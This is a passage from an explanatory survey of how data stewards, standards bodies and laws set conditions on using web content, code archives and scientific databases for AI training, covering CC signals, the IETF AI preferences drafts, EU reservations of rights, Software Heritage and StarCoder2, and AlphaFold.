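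In 2025 Mozilla opened the Data Collective, a platform where the people who upload a dataset choose its licence and can set conditions on access. Users must have an account and accept the terms before downloading, which creates a contract. Common Voice moved there the same year and kept its open terms. The platform lists several hundred datasets, but many are single-language datasets from Common Voice, so the total is a poor measure of how many communities have set their own conditions.

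The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), which African researchers wrote with the continent's languages in mind, sets different terms depending on the user's country. Users in developing countries get generous terms and have to give credit, while those in richer countries are expected to return some benefit to the community that the data came from. In a May 2026 post on its plans, Creative Commons cited NOODL among the work informing its research on conditional access.

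Institutions that hold Indigenous heritage may need to decide whether to publish it at all. Copyright may have expired in a museum's century-old recording of a ceremony, for example, even though the community never agreed to its release. In September 2026 Creative Commons and Local Contexts, an organisation that helps Indigenous communities attach their own terms to such material, published joint guidance for museums, libraries and archives. Harris (2026), in *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Data*, writes that the guidance aims to show how Creative Commons licences and Local Contexts' labels can work together. According to the announcement, there may be good reasons not to digitise an item or share it openly, and institutions are expected to involve the community before they decide.

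The labels state a community's expectations about use. A film still in the announcement, for example, belongs to the Penobscot Nation and Local Contexts and has labels for attribution, outreach and non-commercial use. A label's force depends on the institution's access rules and the user's good faith, because it is not a licence. An AI developer who copies the image from a web page may not copy the label with it. The guidance is only a few months old. A museum that had adopted the labels described its experience at the launch event, but institutions will need longer to change how they catalogue whole collections.

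### Equal terms and unequal users

NOODL's tiers conflict with a basic rule of open data. The Open Definition, which the Open Knowledge Foundation maintains, bars licences that discriminate against any person or group. As with software, this rule makes it practical to combine material from many sources. Tiers by country also produce odd results. A volunteer in London who builds a free Igbo keyboard would face stricter terms than a large bank in Lagos, and a multinational could download the data on the easier terms through a subsidiary in Nairobi.

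Supporters of tiers reply that the same terms can benefit some users more than others. A school in rural South Africa and Google may both download a speech dataset, but only Google has the computers and engineers to turn it into a product that millions will use. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) add in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* that powerful technology firms are "locking up data through exclusive agreements". Those firms can use whatever data others share without sharing the data they buy.

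The largest AI companies gained a great deal from Common Crawl's archive, but stricter terms would probably have hurt university laboratories more. Google already crawls the web for its search engine and could have managed without the archive, while a university laboratory could not. More than 10,000 research papers cite Common Crawl's data.

The case for tiers is therefore much stronger for scarce data. A community that holds the only large collection of recordings in its language can ask a rich company for a fair return, because the company cannot get such a collection elsewhere. The community could no longer call the data open, and some researchers would go elsewhere, but it may reasonably accept those losses. A map or a web archive gets its value from wide reuse and has already been widely copied, so the same terms would do more harm and achieve less.

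Creative Commons is considering a different criterion for its planned tool. Organisations that download in bulk and strain a collection's servers might face extra conditions, while public-interest uses would be exempt. This avoids sorting people by country, but somebody still has to decide which uses are in the public interest, and exempt users can pass data on to others who would not qualify. For example, companies trained commercial image generators on a dataset from LAION, a nonprofit.

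## Machine-readable statements of preference

Mozilla's Data Collective can hold users to its terms because they need an account to download anything. Most websites let anyone fetch a page without an account, so a site's owner can usually give an AI developer only the instructions that a crawler reads when it visits, which for thirty years have been in robots.txt.

### The limits of robots.txt

Robots.txt rules specify only crawlers' names and paths, so a site's owner can keep OpenAI's GPTBot away from a folder of photographs but can't let it index the photographs while refusing training. Some companies have worked around this by inventing names that stand for a purpose rather than a separate crawler. A site that disallows Google-Extended, for example, asks Google not to train its Gemini models on pages that Google's ordinary crawler still fetches for search. Each company chooses its own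 names, so site owners have to look up each company's and keep checking for new ones.

In September 2024 the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the long-term design of the internet, held a workshop on the problem. Attendees came from AI companies, publishers, Creative Commons, Wikimedia and Common Crawl. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) quotes one participant as saying that "robots.txt is broken and we broke it".

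The participants' main difficulty was that a crawler reads robots.txt when it fetches a page, but the use the publisher objects to may come months later and in another company's product. If a search engine uses one crawl for both its index and its models, a newspaper has to accept both uses or lose its visitors from search. If Common Crawl fetches the page, the developer who trains on it may never see the newspaper's robots.txt.

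Developers could not follow some preferences even if they knew about them. For example, a photographer might allow training for non-commercial purposes only. A general-purpose model draws on all its training data together, so its developer cannot remove one photograph's influence whenever the customer is a business. The developer would have to leave the photograph out or train a separate model for each combination of preferences.

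The file also does little for authors, who cannot edit it. If somebody copies a YouTube video to another site, the preferences set on the first site do not apply to the copy. An author could embed a preference in the work, but many sites strip such data from images to make them smaller or to protect privacy, and plain text has no place to store it. A registry could recognise copies by a digital fingerprint. That works for commercial music, but the participants doubted it would work for the whole web.

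They noted most often that nobody could monitor whether developers complied, but they broadly agreed that the first round of standards should leave out enforcement and auditing.

### The first CC signals

Creative Commons published its own proposal in June 2025. It wrote CC signals for organisations with large collections, such as a museum with 200,000 photographs of insects, that were willing to let machines use them on certain conditions. Creative Commons proposed four conditions:

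- *Credit.* The developer cites the dataset at a minimum. A system that retrieves documents also links to the collection in its answers.
- *Direct contribution.* The developer gives the steward money or help in kind, "based on a good faith valuation" of how much it uses the collection and what it can afford.
- *Ecosystem contribution.* The developer gives similar support to the wider commons.
- *Open.* The AI system must meet the Open Source AI Definition or one of the top two classes of the Linux Foundation's framework.

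Every signal included credit. A steward could choose credit alone or add one of the other three.

The steward would attach the signal as an exception to a refusal. Creative Commons' *cc-signals* (2025) gives the example `ai-use=n;exceptions=cc-cr`, in which `ai-use` is the category of use, `n` refuses it, and `cc-cr` makes an exception for anyone who gives credit. The steward could put this line in robots.txt or have the server send it in an HTTP header, the technical information that accompanies every page or file.

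CC signals took their syntax from a draft internet standard, which requires software to ignore any addition it doesn't recognise. A crawler not programmed to recognise CC signals would therefore read only the museum's refusal and miss the exception for developers who give credit. That would protect the museum from developers who give no credit, but it would also turn away a university laboratory that would have given it.

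A signal might have legal effect if the steward owned the copyright, but many stewards do not. Creative Commons described the project as "more like defining manners for machines" and gave several reasons to expect developers to respect the signals. Crawlers had mostly followed robots.txt for years, people had widely adopted Creative Commons licences with very little litigation, and developers have an interest in treating people who publish well because they need them to keep publishing.

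None of these reasons is very strong. Search engines honoured robots.txt while they were sending visitors to the sites they crawled, and several workshop participants pointed out that AI training offers sites no such return. Lawsuits over Creative Commons licences are rare, but a reuser who ignores a licence still risks a copyright infringement claim. The argument from self-interest has a free-rider problem, since a developer who takes everything gets the whole benefit while all developers share the damage to publishing. At least one AI company at the workshop seemed unworried about opt-outs, saying that "there are plenty of tokens available".

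The public response was often hostile. Downes (2025), a Canadian writer on education technology, objected that the signals were not a social contract, as Creative Commons had presented them, and suggested another exception called "cc-payMEpayME". In August 2025 Creative Commons' *We Asked, You Answered* summarised comments from hundreds of people. Many doubted that asking politely would work on companies that already ignored licences and robots.txt. Others thought the signals made AI training look legitimate without protecting creators, and asked why there was no way to refuse.

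The draft standard already let people refuse AI use, so a steward who wanted none at all could leave off the exception. But an illustrator who read only Creative Commons' four signals would have seen that all of them allowed AI use. Creative Commons acknowledged that it had designed the signals for holders of large datasets, and that building them on a protocol open to anyone with a website had obscured this.

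Creative Commons' *CC Signals* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the organisation was planning to test "some measure of legal enforceability" on Mozilla's platform. In April 2026 it accepted the central criticism that "preference signals without enforcement do not meaningfully shift power", which its *Update on CC Signals* reports as clear and consistent feedback. It has since redesigned CC signals around a contract for bulk access.

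### Two categories and three states

The draft standard comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, including the 2022 version of robots.txt. Its AI Preferences group is working on two documents, one to define the terms and one to explain how to attach them to web pages. The 19 August version of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines only two categories of use. Paul Keller works for Open Future, a European think tank, and Martin Thomson works for Mozilla.

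*AI model training*, written `train-ai`, means using a work to modify the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content.

*Search*, written `search`, means using a work in an application whose main purpose is to pick out works and send users to them. A result must link to where the search engine found the work, and any excerpt must help the user judge whether the work is relevant. Summaries do not count as search. Anyone who allows search also allows the search engine to train models on the work, if it uses those models only for search.

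Each category is set to "y" or "n", so the line `train-ai=y, search=n` allows training and refuses search. Software that reads the line records each category as allowed, disallowed or, if the line does not mention it, unknown. Most web pages carry no such statement, so both categories would be unknown for them. Keller and Thomson take no position on how a developer should treat an unknown category, so a cautious company could treat it as a refusal and a competitor could treat it as permission.

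The format recognizes only the single letters `y` and `n` as values, so writing `train-ai=no` expresses no preference. A capital letter in a category name invalidates the whole line.

*Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) describes how a site would publish its preferences. Gary Illyes works for Google and co-wrote the 2022 version of robots.txt. A site could add a line beginning with "Content-Usage" to robots.txt, or send the same statement in an HTTP header. The existing rules would still control which pages a crawler may fetch, and the new line would state a preference about how those pages are used afterwards. A site could refuse training in general but allow it for one folder, because the rule with the longest matching path applies. A new preference would not apply to pages that a crawler has already fetched.

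If statements from different sources conflict, software applies the most restrictive one in each category, so "n" overrides "y", and "y" overrides unknown.

Suppose an entomologist uploads a photograph of honey bees to a photo-sharing site that lets users set a preference for each picture. She chooses `train-ai=n`, which the site sends in the picture's header, but the site's robots.txt contains `train-ai=y, search=y`. A beekeeper uploads a similar photograph to a different site and chooses `train-ai=y, search=y`, hoping every model will learn what a healthy hive looks like. That site sells training licences, so its robots.txt contains `train-ai=n`.

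| Photograph and use | Author's header | Host's robots.txt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entomologist's, training | Disallowed | Allowed | Disallowed |
| Entomologist's, search | Unknown | Allowed | Allowed |
| Beekeeper's, training | Allowed | Disallowed | Disallowed |
| Beekeeper's, search | Allowed | Unknown | Allowed |

The rule suits the entomologist, but she depends on the site to offer the setting and send the header. Without the header, a crawler would receive only the host's permission. The crawler also cannot reliably determine who wrote either statement.

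The rule does not help the beekeeper, because a host's refusal always overrides an author's permission. Keller and Thomson also expect agreements to take priority over preferences, so the host could refuse everyone in robots.txt and then sell access to the beekeeper's photograph. If the beekeeper had licensed the photograph under CC BY, a developer would still have the copyright owner's permission to copy it. But a crawler that followed preferences automatically would skip it, so an open work would become harder to use because of a preference its author did not share.

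### How the vocabulary shrank

The IETF's AIPREF Working Group began in January 2025 with a deadline of August that year. Its early drafts covered much more. According to the IETF's *Progress on AI Preferences* (2025), they had terms for training generative and non-generative models, for search, and for using a work when a model answers a question. They also had a general category above the others, which some participants wanted to match European law. Keller argued for this in June 2025, as recorded in the IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2025).

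The use of works in AI answers caused the most disagreement. Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025) describes how arguments over a broad category for AI use shaped the draft that summer. Publishers wanted this category because chatbots that retrieve pages were replacing visits from search engines. IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that publishers also complained that garbled answers, such as "Frankenstein recipes", damaged their brands. Another participant replied that controlling what people do with information after publication conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web.

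In September 2025 the chairs made a last call, the final request for objections before a document moves forward, but it failed. In their slides for the IETF's November meeting, they explained that many new participants had joined and that the disagreements were stronger than they had seemed. They moved the deadline to August 2026. After the last call failed, the group met in Zürich and tried defining categories by what a system produces instead of what goes into it, a change that Open Future traces in *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026). This did not settle the disagreements, and by March 2026 the group had removed most of the contentious terms.

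These changes affected CC signals, whose published examples used the labels `ai-use` and `train-genai`. The August 2026 version contained neither label, so software that followed it would have ignored both, along with the refusals and exceptions that stewards had attached to them.

The group also argued about who might have good reasons to disregard a preference. The December 2025 version, by Keller and Thomson, listed examples such as an organisation that makes captions for deaf viewers, a library that preserves old websites and a university that builds research tools. At the April 2026 meeting, one participant wanted to keep such a list because cautious libraries and universities might otherwise assume they had to obey every signal.

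Timid Robot Zehta of Creative Commons proposed turning the examples into formal exclusions. Under the December text, the captioning organisation would have gone against the author's stated wish, though with good reason, whereas under an exclusion the wish would not have applied to captioning. With a single set of exclusions, the group would also not have had to protect the same uses separately in each category. An opponent replied that writing such exclusions meant making policy on internet access, which was outside the group's remit.

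The opponent was right about procedure, since engineers have no particular authority to decide which uses deserve protection. But a vocabulary without exclusions isn't neutral either. If a government later gives legal force to `train-ai=n`, its officials will start from the IETF's definition, and the captioning organisation will have to ask them for an exemption. The August version omits both the list and the exclusions, and states only that the standard does not address which purposes might justify ignoring a preference.

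A month later, in the version of 14 September 2026, Keller and Thomson added a third category, `ai-use`, for giving a work to a generative model as input when the user has not provided it directly. The category would apply if a chatbot found Wikipedia's honey bee article by itself, but not if the user pasted in the text. The group has not decided whether it applies when the user pastes a link.

The September version's definition of training also excludes models that perform only non-generative tasks, such as sorting spam. A poll at the April meeting had favoured a definition covering AI models in general. Zehta and others had warned that a narrow definition would let a company train a model for some other purpose and later use it to generate text or images.

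In November 2026 both documents were still working drafts, and the vocabulary carried a notice that it did not reflect the group's consensus. The group had missed its second deadline. It had sessions planned for the IETF's meeting in San Francisco that month, and messages on the IETF mailing list show members discussing accessibility and voting on whether to meet again in February 2027. Few sites are likely to use an unfinished standard. In October, Lumar, a company that audits websites, rated the standard's adoption as "specification only" on its page *AIPREF Content-Usage*.

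### When a signal has legal force

Whether a developer must obey a stated preference depends on the jurisdiction. In the United States, robots.txt has little legal force of its own. In December 2025, Judge Stein compared the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass when he dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had bypassed a technical barrier by ignoring it.

In the European Union, a statement of preference can remove a company's legal basis for copying a work by opting the work out of the text and data mining exception that companies rely on. The 2019 copyright directive calls this opt-out a reservation of rights and requires the copyright owner to make it expressly and "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". After a valid reservation, a company needs permission or another exception to copy the work.

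Courts have begun to decide which statements are sufficient to reserve rights. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court heard a case that the news publisher DPG Media brought against HowardsHome, a media-monitoring service. DPG's robots.txt disallowed a few AI crawlers by name, including GPTBot. The court held that this did not reserve the publisher's rights against HowardsHome, whose crawler was not on the list. A publisher that lists crawlers by name therefore has a legal problem as well as a practical one, since it cannot list crawlers it has never heard of.

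The LAION case in Hamburg concerned whether a ban on automated downloading, written in ordinary language, was machine-readable. The ban was in the terms of use of the agency that displayed Robert Kneschke's photograph. In 2024 the regional court suggested that such a sentence might be machine-readable, because AI systems can understand it. In December 2025 the higher court found that Kneschke had not shown that software could reliably interpret such a sentence in 2021, when LAION copied the picture. On that reasoning the answer may change as technology improves. A developer whose own model can easily read terms of use would find it hard to argue today that a machine cannot understand them, a dispute that a standard signal would avoid.

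But the IETF's vocabulary is narrower than the European right. Under European law an owner can reserve all text and data mining, whereas `train-ai=n` covers only the training of generative models. It would not have applied to a media-monitoring service like HowardsHome. It also would not have applied to IBM's use of Jessamyn West's Flickr photographs in a facial recognition dataset, because facial recognition systems do not generate anything. Keller had wanted a general category for this reason.

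Reservations are also an awkward fit for openly licensed works. Only the copyright owner can make one, so a line the Wikimedia Foundation added to its robots.txt would not clearly reserve the rights of Wikipedia's editors. Even if the editors reserved their rights, a developer could still rely on the CC BY-SA licence. A reservation would make more difference to a photographer who uses a NonCommercial licence, since a company could then rely on neither the exception nor the licence. The photographer would have to state the reservation separately, because Creative Commons has said since 2021 that choosing one of its licences is not a reservation.

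The EU's AI Act adds a duty that regulators can enforce. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do so. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise several things:

- Their crawlers will read and follow robots.txt, as specified in the IETF's 2022 version.
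- They will respect other machine-readable reservations that a standards body has adopted or that copyright owners already use widely.
- They will not bypass paywalls or other technical barriers, and will avoid sites that authorities have identified as persistent, commercial-scale infringers.
- They will take steps to prevent their models from producing infringing copies.
- They will name a contact for complaints from copyright owners.

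OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

The commitment on robots.txt also covers later versions that the IETF shows to be workable. Illyes and Thomson's document would update the 2022 version, so if the IETF approved it, copyright owners could argue that the signatories had already promised to obey `train-ai=n`. The long dispute over definitions makes sense because a few words in a technical vocabulary could determine what the largest AI companies may copy in Europe.

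Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from these companies and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. If a company ignores a photographer's reservation, the photographer can complain to the company or sue it, but only the Commission can impose the fine.

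The Act may also make breaches a little easier for outsiders to detect. It requires a large company to list, in a summary of its training data, the web domains from which it scraped the most material. A newspaper that has reserved its rights can check the list for its own domain, although a small site is unlikely to appear.

The code's promises about crawling cover only crawlers that a company operates or has somebody operate on its behalf, so they do not apply when a developer downloads FineWeb, the filtered copy of Common Crawl's archive. The AI Act's duty is broader, and the Commission could still ask how that developer identified reservations on the pages in the dataset. The developer could answer for sites in Common Crawl's opt-out registry, but much less easily for sites whose owners had stated a preference only in the terms of use.

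## Conditions on bulk access to code and research archives

A developer who wants billions of files usually needs help from the archive that stores them, so the archive can ask for commitments first. Software Heritage, the Paris-based nonprofit that collects publicly available source code, has set such conditions for AI training. The main archives of research papers and data ask for much less.

### Software Heritage's three conditions

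Inria, France's national computer science institute, launched Software Heritage in 2016 to save code that might vanish when a hosting site closes. The archive copies code from GitHub and thousands of other places, and now holds about 30 billion files from 445 million sources, according to *Software Heritage Identifiers* (Nesbitt, 2026). Its director, Roberto Di Cosmo, told Gent (2025, *Initiative Aims to Enable Ethical Coding LLMs*) that after ChatGPT appeared, his team quickly realised they had the world's largest dataset for training models on code.

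In October 2023 Software Heritage (2023) published a statement on such training. It took for granted that companies would build code-writing models and asked "how they should be built and who they should benefit". Anyone training on the archive has to accept three conditions:

- *An open model.* The developer releases the resulting model under "a suitable open license", with the documentation and tools needed to use it.
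- *Identified data.* The developer states exactly which files it took from the archive, for example by publishing their identifiers.
- *Exclusion.* Authors get a way, "where possible", to keep their code out before training begins.

Software Heritage owns almost none of the code it archives, so it can't enforce these conditions through copyright. Instead, it cooperates on bulk use only with organisations that commit to the principles. Anyone can still look up individual files on its website.

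Software Heritage's first condition is stricter than the GPL. The GPL's copyleft does not apply to a model that stays on its developer's servers, but Software Heritage's terms would require the developer to release it. However, those terms bind only those who agreed to them.

Software Heritage's *Ethical Charter for using the archive data* asks people with access to the full archive not to redistribute large parts of it. If they need to share a dataset, the charter asks them to publish a list of identifiers so that others can get the files from the archive itself. One stated reason is that everyone who receives the data will have the same obligations. Common Crawl has no such arrangement, and its archive circulates in dozens of filtered copies.

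### Identifiers computed from the files

A web address gives a file's location, but the file there may later change or disappear. Software Heritage's identifiers, called SWHIDs, depend only on the contents. They are computed with a hash function, which turns any sequence of bytes into a short code. The same bytes always produce the same code, and even the smallest change produces a completely different one.

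To identify a file, a program puts a short header in front of it (the word "blob", the file's length and a zero byte) and hashes the result. A file containing only "hello world" and a line break is 12 bytes long, and its identifier is `swh:1:cnt:3b18e512dba79e4c8300dd08aeb37f8e728b8dad`, where `cnt` stands for content. Git, the version-control tool most programmers use, computes the same 40-character hash.

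A folder's identifier comes from the names and identifiers of everything inside it. Changing one character in a file therefore changes the identifiers of that file, its folder and every folder above. The method became an international standard in April 2025. The SWHID Working Group's *International Standard for Software Artifact Identification* stresses that the method needs no central registry.

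A meteorologist who has written a program to clean up rainfall records can check whether a model's developer used it. She computes the file's identifier on her laptop and searches for it in the developer's published list. A match shows that the dataset includes her exact file, without her having to download the dataset or trust anyone's description of it. Other researchers can retrieve the listed files and check whether they contain the answers to a test the model did well on.

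But the list includes only the files the developer chose to declare, so it may leave out others used in training. The search also misses copies with small edits, because even an added space prevents a match. Linking a model's answers to particular files is harder still. In slides from a May 2026 talk, *From Software Heritage to CodeCommons*, Di Cosmo (2026) calls transparency about training data "easy" and attribution of a model's output "challenging".

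### StarCoder2

The first large test was StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models released in February 2024 by BigCode, an open research collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team took the archive's latest copy of each GitHub repository (a project's folder of code) and kept only the main version. The resulting raw data, called The Stack v2, came to 67.5 terabytes. After the team removed duplicates, malware and low-quality files and added text from other sources, the training set was about 3 terabytes, or more than 900 billion tokens.

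The team had no record of a project-wide licence for 97 percent of the repositories, so they ran a program that looks for licence texts in files with names such as LICENSE or README and applies what it finds to the other files in the same folder and its subfolders. They kept code under permissive licences and code for which the program found no licence. They left out copyleft code, partly because they were unsure how its developers felt about training and partly because there was relatively little of it.

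The first version of The Stack contained only permissively licensed code. BigCode later included code with no licence, which is hard to defend as respect for authors because copyright reserves all rights by default. The dataset therefore included work by many programmers who had given no permission, while excluding work by many who had given permission on conditions.

To meet the condition on exclusion, BigCode updated a website where programmers could check whether their repositories were in the dataset, and announced on X that it would soon start training. Programmers had until 20 November 2023, a month after Software Heritage's statement, to ask for removal. BigCode then removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations, or 22,066 files. Its malware scan removed more than twice as many files. Lozhkov and colleagues report the number of removals but not the number of requests,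 so it is unclear what share BigCode honoured. The total may be low because few programmers objected or because few had heard about the deadline.

BigCode did more than the condition on identification required. It published the files' identifiers, built a search index of the code, and made a tool that checks whether a long passage appears word for word in the training data. The tool also covers the parts that were not code, including about 30 billion tokens from arXiv papers and 6 billion from Wikipedia. The people who wrote that text could not opt out, because the code archive's conditions applied only to its own material.

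The models' licence meets the first condition only on a loose reading of "open". Anyone can use StarCoder2 without paying, but the licence forbids a list of harmful uses, and anyone who passes the model on has to impose the same or similar restrictions. The Free Software Foundation rejects licences of this kind, and the Open Source Initiative's definition requires freedom to use a system for any purpose. Software Heritage was nevertheless satisfied, and presents StarCoder2 as proof that its principles do not hold back innovation (Software Heritage, 2025). The largest version did match or beat Meta's CodeLlama-34B, a model more than twice its size, though both are now far behind the best models.

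### Complaints about opting out

Some free software developers thought the third condition was much too weak. One of them, posting as see shy jo, called it "a figleaf for extractive behavior" and was disappointed in an archive he had respected. Another participant, Gergely Nagy, suggested that a model for free software should include only code whose authors had opted in.

Stefano Zacchiroli, who co-founded the archive, replied that he had contributed to the principles but was not the decision maker. He argued that companies were building code models anyway, and that free software would be at a disadvantage if all of them were proprietary. He agreed that developers should not be turned against such a model, but pointed out that they disagree among themselves, especially between those who favour permissive licences and those who favour copyleft.

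Zacchiroli's argument supports the first condition better than the third, because a free model could be useful to free software whether developers opted in or out. BigCode could have come much closer to consent by leaving out the files with no licence, since a permissive licence already allows copying if the copier keeps the author's notice. This would have avoided the practical objection to opting in, which is that nobody could contact the developers of hundreds of millions of projects, many of them abandoned.

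Credit would still have been a problem. A participant posting as mirabilos, who prefers permissive licences, said that he gives up most of his rights in exchange for credit and expects people to take it seriously. Zacchiroli asked whether it would be acceptable for everything a model produced to come with one enormous file of credits covering the whole training set. Mirabilos said it would, and compared the file to the long lists of notices in Android devices. Such a file would comply with many licences, but a reader could not use it to find out where a given line of code came from.

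BigCode planned to release a new version of its dataset about every three months, without the code that people had asked it to remove, and users had to agree to move to the latest version. But in *Legal issue(s)*, arborelia complained that Hugging Face was still distributing an older version of The Stack v2 that contained her opted-out code, and that BigCode had trained StarCoder2 on that version. Opting out after training had little effect on the model, because deleting a file from a dataset does not remove its influence from the model's parameters, and retraining for each request would be far too expensive.

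BigCode also had to verify that requests came from the real authors, and did this through their GitHub accounts. This works for someone who owns a repository, but not for a programmer who contributed code to somebody else's project or whose work another user has copied to GitHub.

### The Stack v3 and the route around the archive

All of the code repositories that BigCode took from Software Heritage were originally on GitHub, so a developer who dislikes the archive's conditions can go to GitHub directly. Hugging Face built *The Stack v3* this way and released it in July 2026. The dataset contains more than 110 terabytes of code from 224 million repositories. The company still used Software Heritage's catalogue, along with a public record of GitHub activity, to work out which repositories to visit.

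Convenience seems to have been the main reason. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that The Stack v2 supplied only identifiers, so users had to fetch the files from the archive. The new version includes the files, and its code is two years newer.

The Stack v2's identifiers were a nuisance to users, but they gave Software Heritage leverage. Users had to get the files from the archive, and bulk downloads required an agreement with Software Heritage and Inria. Someone who downloads The Stack v3 does not deal with the archive and has no duty to release a model. Under the dataset's own licence, users only have to give credit, though they must also follow the licences on the original code.

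Hugging Face kept most of BigCode's other practices. It excludes copyleft code, lets programmers check for their repositories and request removal, and records the exact version of each repository it copied. It also still includes files with no detected licence. Leandro von Werra, who co-led BigCode and worked on the new dataset, had earlier praised the archive's principles for ensuring that models "benefit all of humanity". The practices Hugging Face kept are ones a dataset's publisher can carry out alone. Whoever trains a model decides whether to release it openly, and Hugging Face did not make open release a condition of using the dataset.

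Even before the release, Software Heritage had trouble knowing who followed its principles. In his May 2026 talk, Di Cosmo told an audience of AI developers, "You are all using the Stack V2", and asked which of them respected the principles or gave anything back. He named Switzerland's Apertus, India's Param2 and the K2 models from Abu Dhabi among the projects that relied on The Stack. Several had used it "transitively", through another dataset. An archive can refuse further help to developers who break a promise, but that is a mild penalty for those who already have the files, and it doesn't apply to those who never made the promise.

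### CodeCommons

Software Heritage is now trying to make its conditions attractive by offering something better than raw code. In early 2025 it began CodeCommons, a project to build a shared platform for selecting and documenting training data, with €5 million from the French government. The project was originally planned to last two years, but Di Cosmo gives its length as 32 months in his 2026 slides. According to Gent, developers will have to accept the archive's ethical principles to get access.

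Every team that trains models on public code downloads much the same files, removes the duplicates and tries to work out the licences. CodeCommons would do this once for everybody, addressing the waste that StarCoder2 exposed. A presentation by Software Heritage compares the project to a self-service shop, where a customer might ask for the most important Python code from the last two years that is under certain licences, has no known security flaws and is used by astronomers.

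That could be worth more to a small laboratory than crawling GitHub directly. It is a weaker incentive for a large company, which can afford to clean its own data and gives up much more by releasing its model.

The project's partners also want programmers to state their AI preferences inside the code. Few programmers can edit their host's robots.txt, and an instruction in a web page's header is lost when somebody copies the repository. *Proposal: AI Preference Attachments for Source Code and VCS* (Aynaud, 2026), a March message to the IETF's group on AI preferences, proposed a file that would sit in the repository, as a licence does, and be copied along with it. Felix Reda of GitHub supported the approach. John Mueller of Google asked how a general-purpose crawler would identify a software repository, and whether it would have to search every text file for such statements.

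Under the proposal, exclusion would depend much less on a single deadline, since an author could state a preference on the day a project begins. The proposal would not help with older copies that lack the file. The file would also only signal a preference, so Software Heritage would have to make following it a term of access, which its third condition arguably already does.

CodeCommons was still under construction in autumn 2026, when its partners met in Paris. In his May slides, Di Cosmo mentioned first prototypes of a tool that searches for similar code, which could help users find the source of a model's output. He had told Gent that it was "up in the air" whether the project could reach all its goals with the time and money available.

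### What research archives permit

Research archives have not asked for open models. What they permit depends mostly on who holds the rights in the works.

arXiv lets authors choose among several licences. Some pick CC BY, which permits any reuse with credit. Many choose arXiv's own "non-exclusive license to distribute", which lets arXiv publish the paper but gives readers no permission to republish or adapt it. To train on such a paper, a developer needs a copyright exception or the author's consent. The metadata, including titles, authors and abstracts, is free for any use under CC0, the Creative Commons waiver.

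arXiv asks automated users of its programming interfaces to make no more than one request every three seconds. At that pace, a program that fetched three million papers one by one would need more than three months. For large jobs arXiv puts the papers in Amazon's storage service, where the downloader pays for the transfer. At Amazon's usual rate of about nine cents a gigabyte, ten terabytes would cost around $900. The arXiv text in StarCoder2's training data came by this route, through a dataset that another group had assembled. The fee protects arXiv's budget without asking anyone what the papers are for.

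PubMed Central is the US National Library of Medicine's free collection of biomedical articles. Most people can read everything in it, but only the open-access subset is available for reuse. The library sorts that subset by licence into articles that allow commercial use, articles that allow only non-commercial use, and others with their own terms. This sorting makes it easy for a careful AI company to take only the articles that allow commercial use. Users may download the subset in bulk only through designated services, and the library forbids crawlers from systematically collecting articles from the ordinary website. It adds no condition about models trained on the articles.

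The Protein Data Bank has stored the three-dimensional structures of proteins since 1971. Its data files are under CC0, so anyone can use them for any purpose, including commercial AI training. The archive asks users to credit the scientists who determined a structure but does not require it. Scientists normally have to deposit a structure to publish a paper about it, so the archive holds nearly every structure they report.

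| Archive | Rights in the works | Bulk delivery | Condition on a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Heritage | Authors' licences, or none | By agreement | Release under an open licence |
| arXiv | Licence the author chose; metadata free | Amazon storage, at the user's cost | None |
| PubMed Central's open-access subset | Licence on each article | Free, through designated services | None beyond the article's licence |
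| Protein Data Bank | Waived under CC0 | Free | None |

### What AlphaFold gave back

The Protein Data Bank made possible Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which may be the most celebrated use of AI in science. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape a protein folds into from its sequence of amino acids, whereas working out the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures from the archive, along with large public databases of protein sequences. The archive has estimated that replacing one structure would cost roughly $100,000, which would make the 170,000 structures worth about $17 billion, most of it public money.

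DeepMind did not have to give anything in return for this, but it gave back more than most archives have received from any user. In July 2021 it published the method and released the code under an open-source licence. It first limited the model's parameters to non-commercial use, then lifted that limit in early 2022. With the European Bioinformatics Institute, it set up a free database under CC BY that grew to more than 200 million predicted structures.

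DeepMind set stricter conditions for AlphaFold 3, which can also predict how proteins bind to drugs. When it published the paper in May 2024, it withheld the code and offered a website with a daily limit on predictions and a ban on commercial use. Hundreds of scientists protested that they could not check the results. Six months later, DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use and began giving the model's parameters to academics who applied for them. The terms forbid using the model's predictions to train a competing model. Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company with the same owner, can use the technology commercially.

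DeepMind released an open model and then a restricted one, and the Protein Data Bank, which set no conditions, could not object to either. A rule like Software Heritage's would have required DeepMind to open AlphaFold 3. The Protein Data Bank might have had the bargaining power to impose such a rule, because no other collection comes close to replacing it, whereas GitHub can replace most of Software Heritage. The archive would have needed contracts, because the positions of atoms in a molecule are facts that copyright does not protect. Anyone who had downloaded the files before then could have kept using them.

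The lack of conditions also limited the damage, because other groups could train on the same structures. In November 2024, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, a model similar to AlphaFold 3, under a licence that allows commercial use. For the Protein Data Bank, keeping the data open to rivals may have been a better safeguard than imposing conditions on one company. This worked because a university team could afford to train such a model, but few groups could afford to rebuild a leading language model from Common Crawl.

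### Crawlers at the repositories' doors

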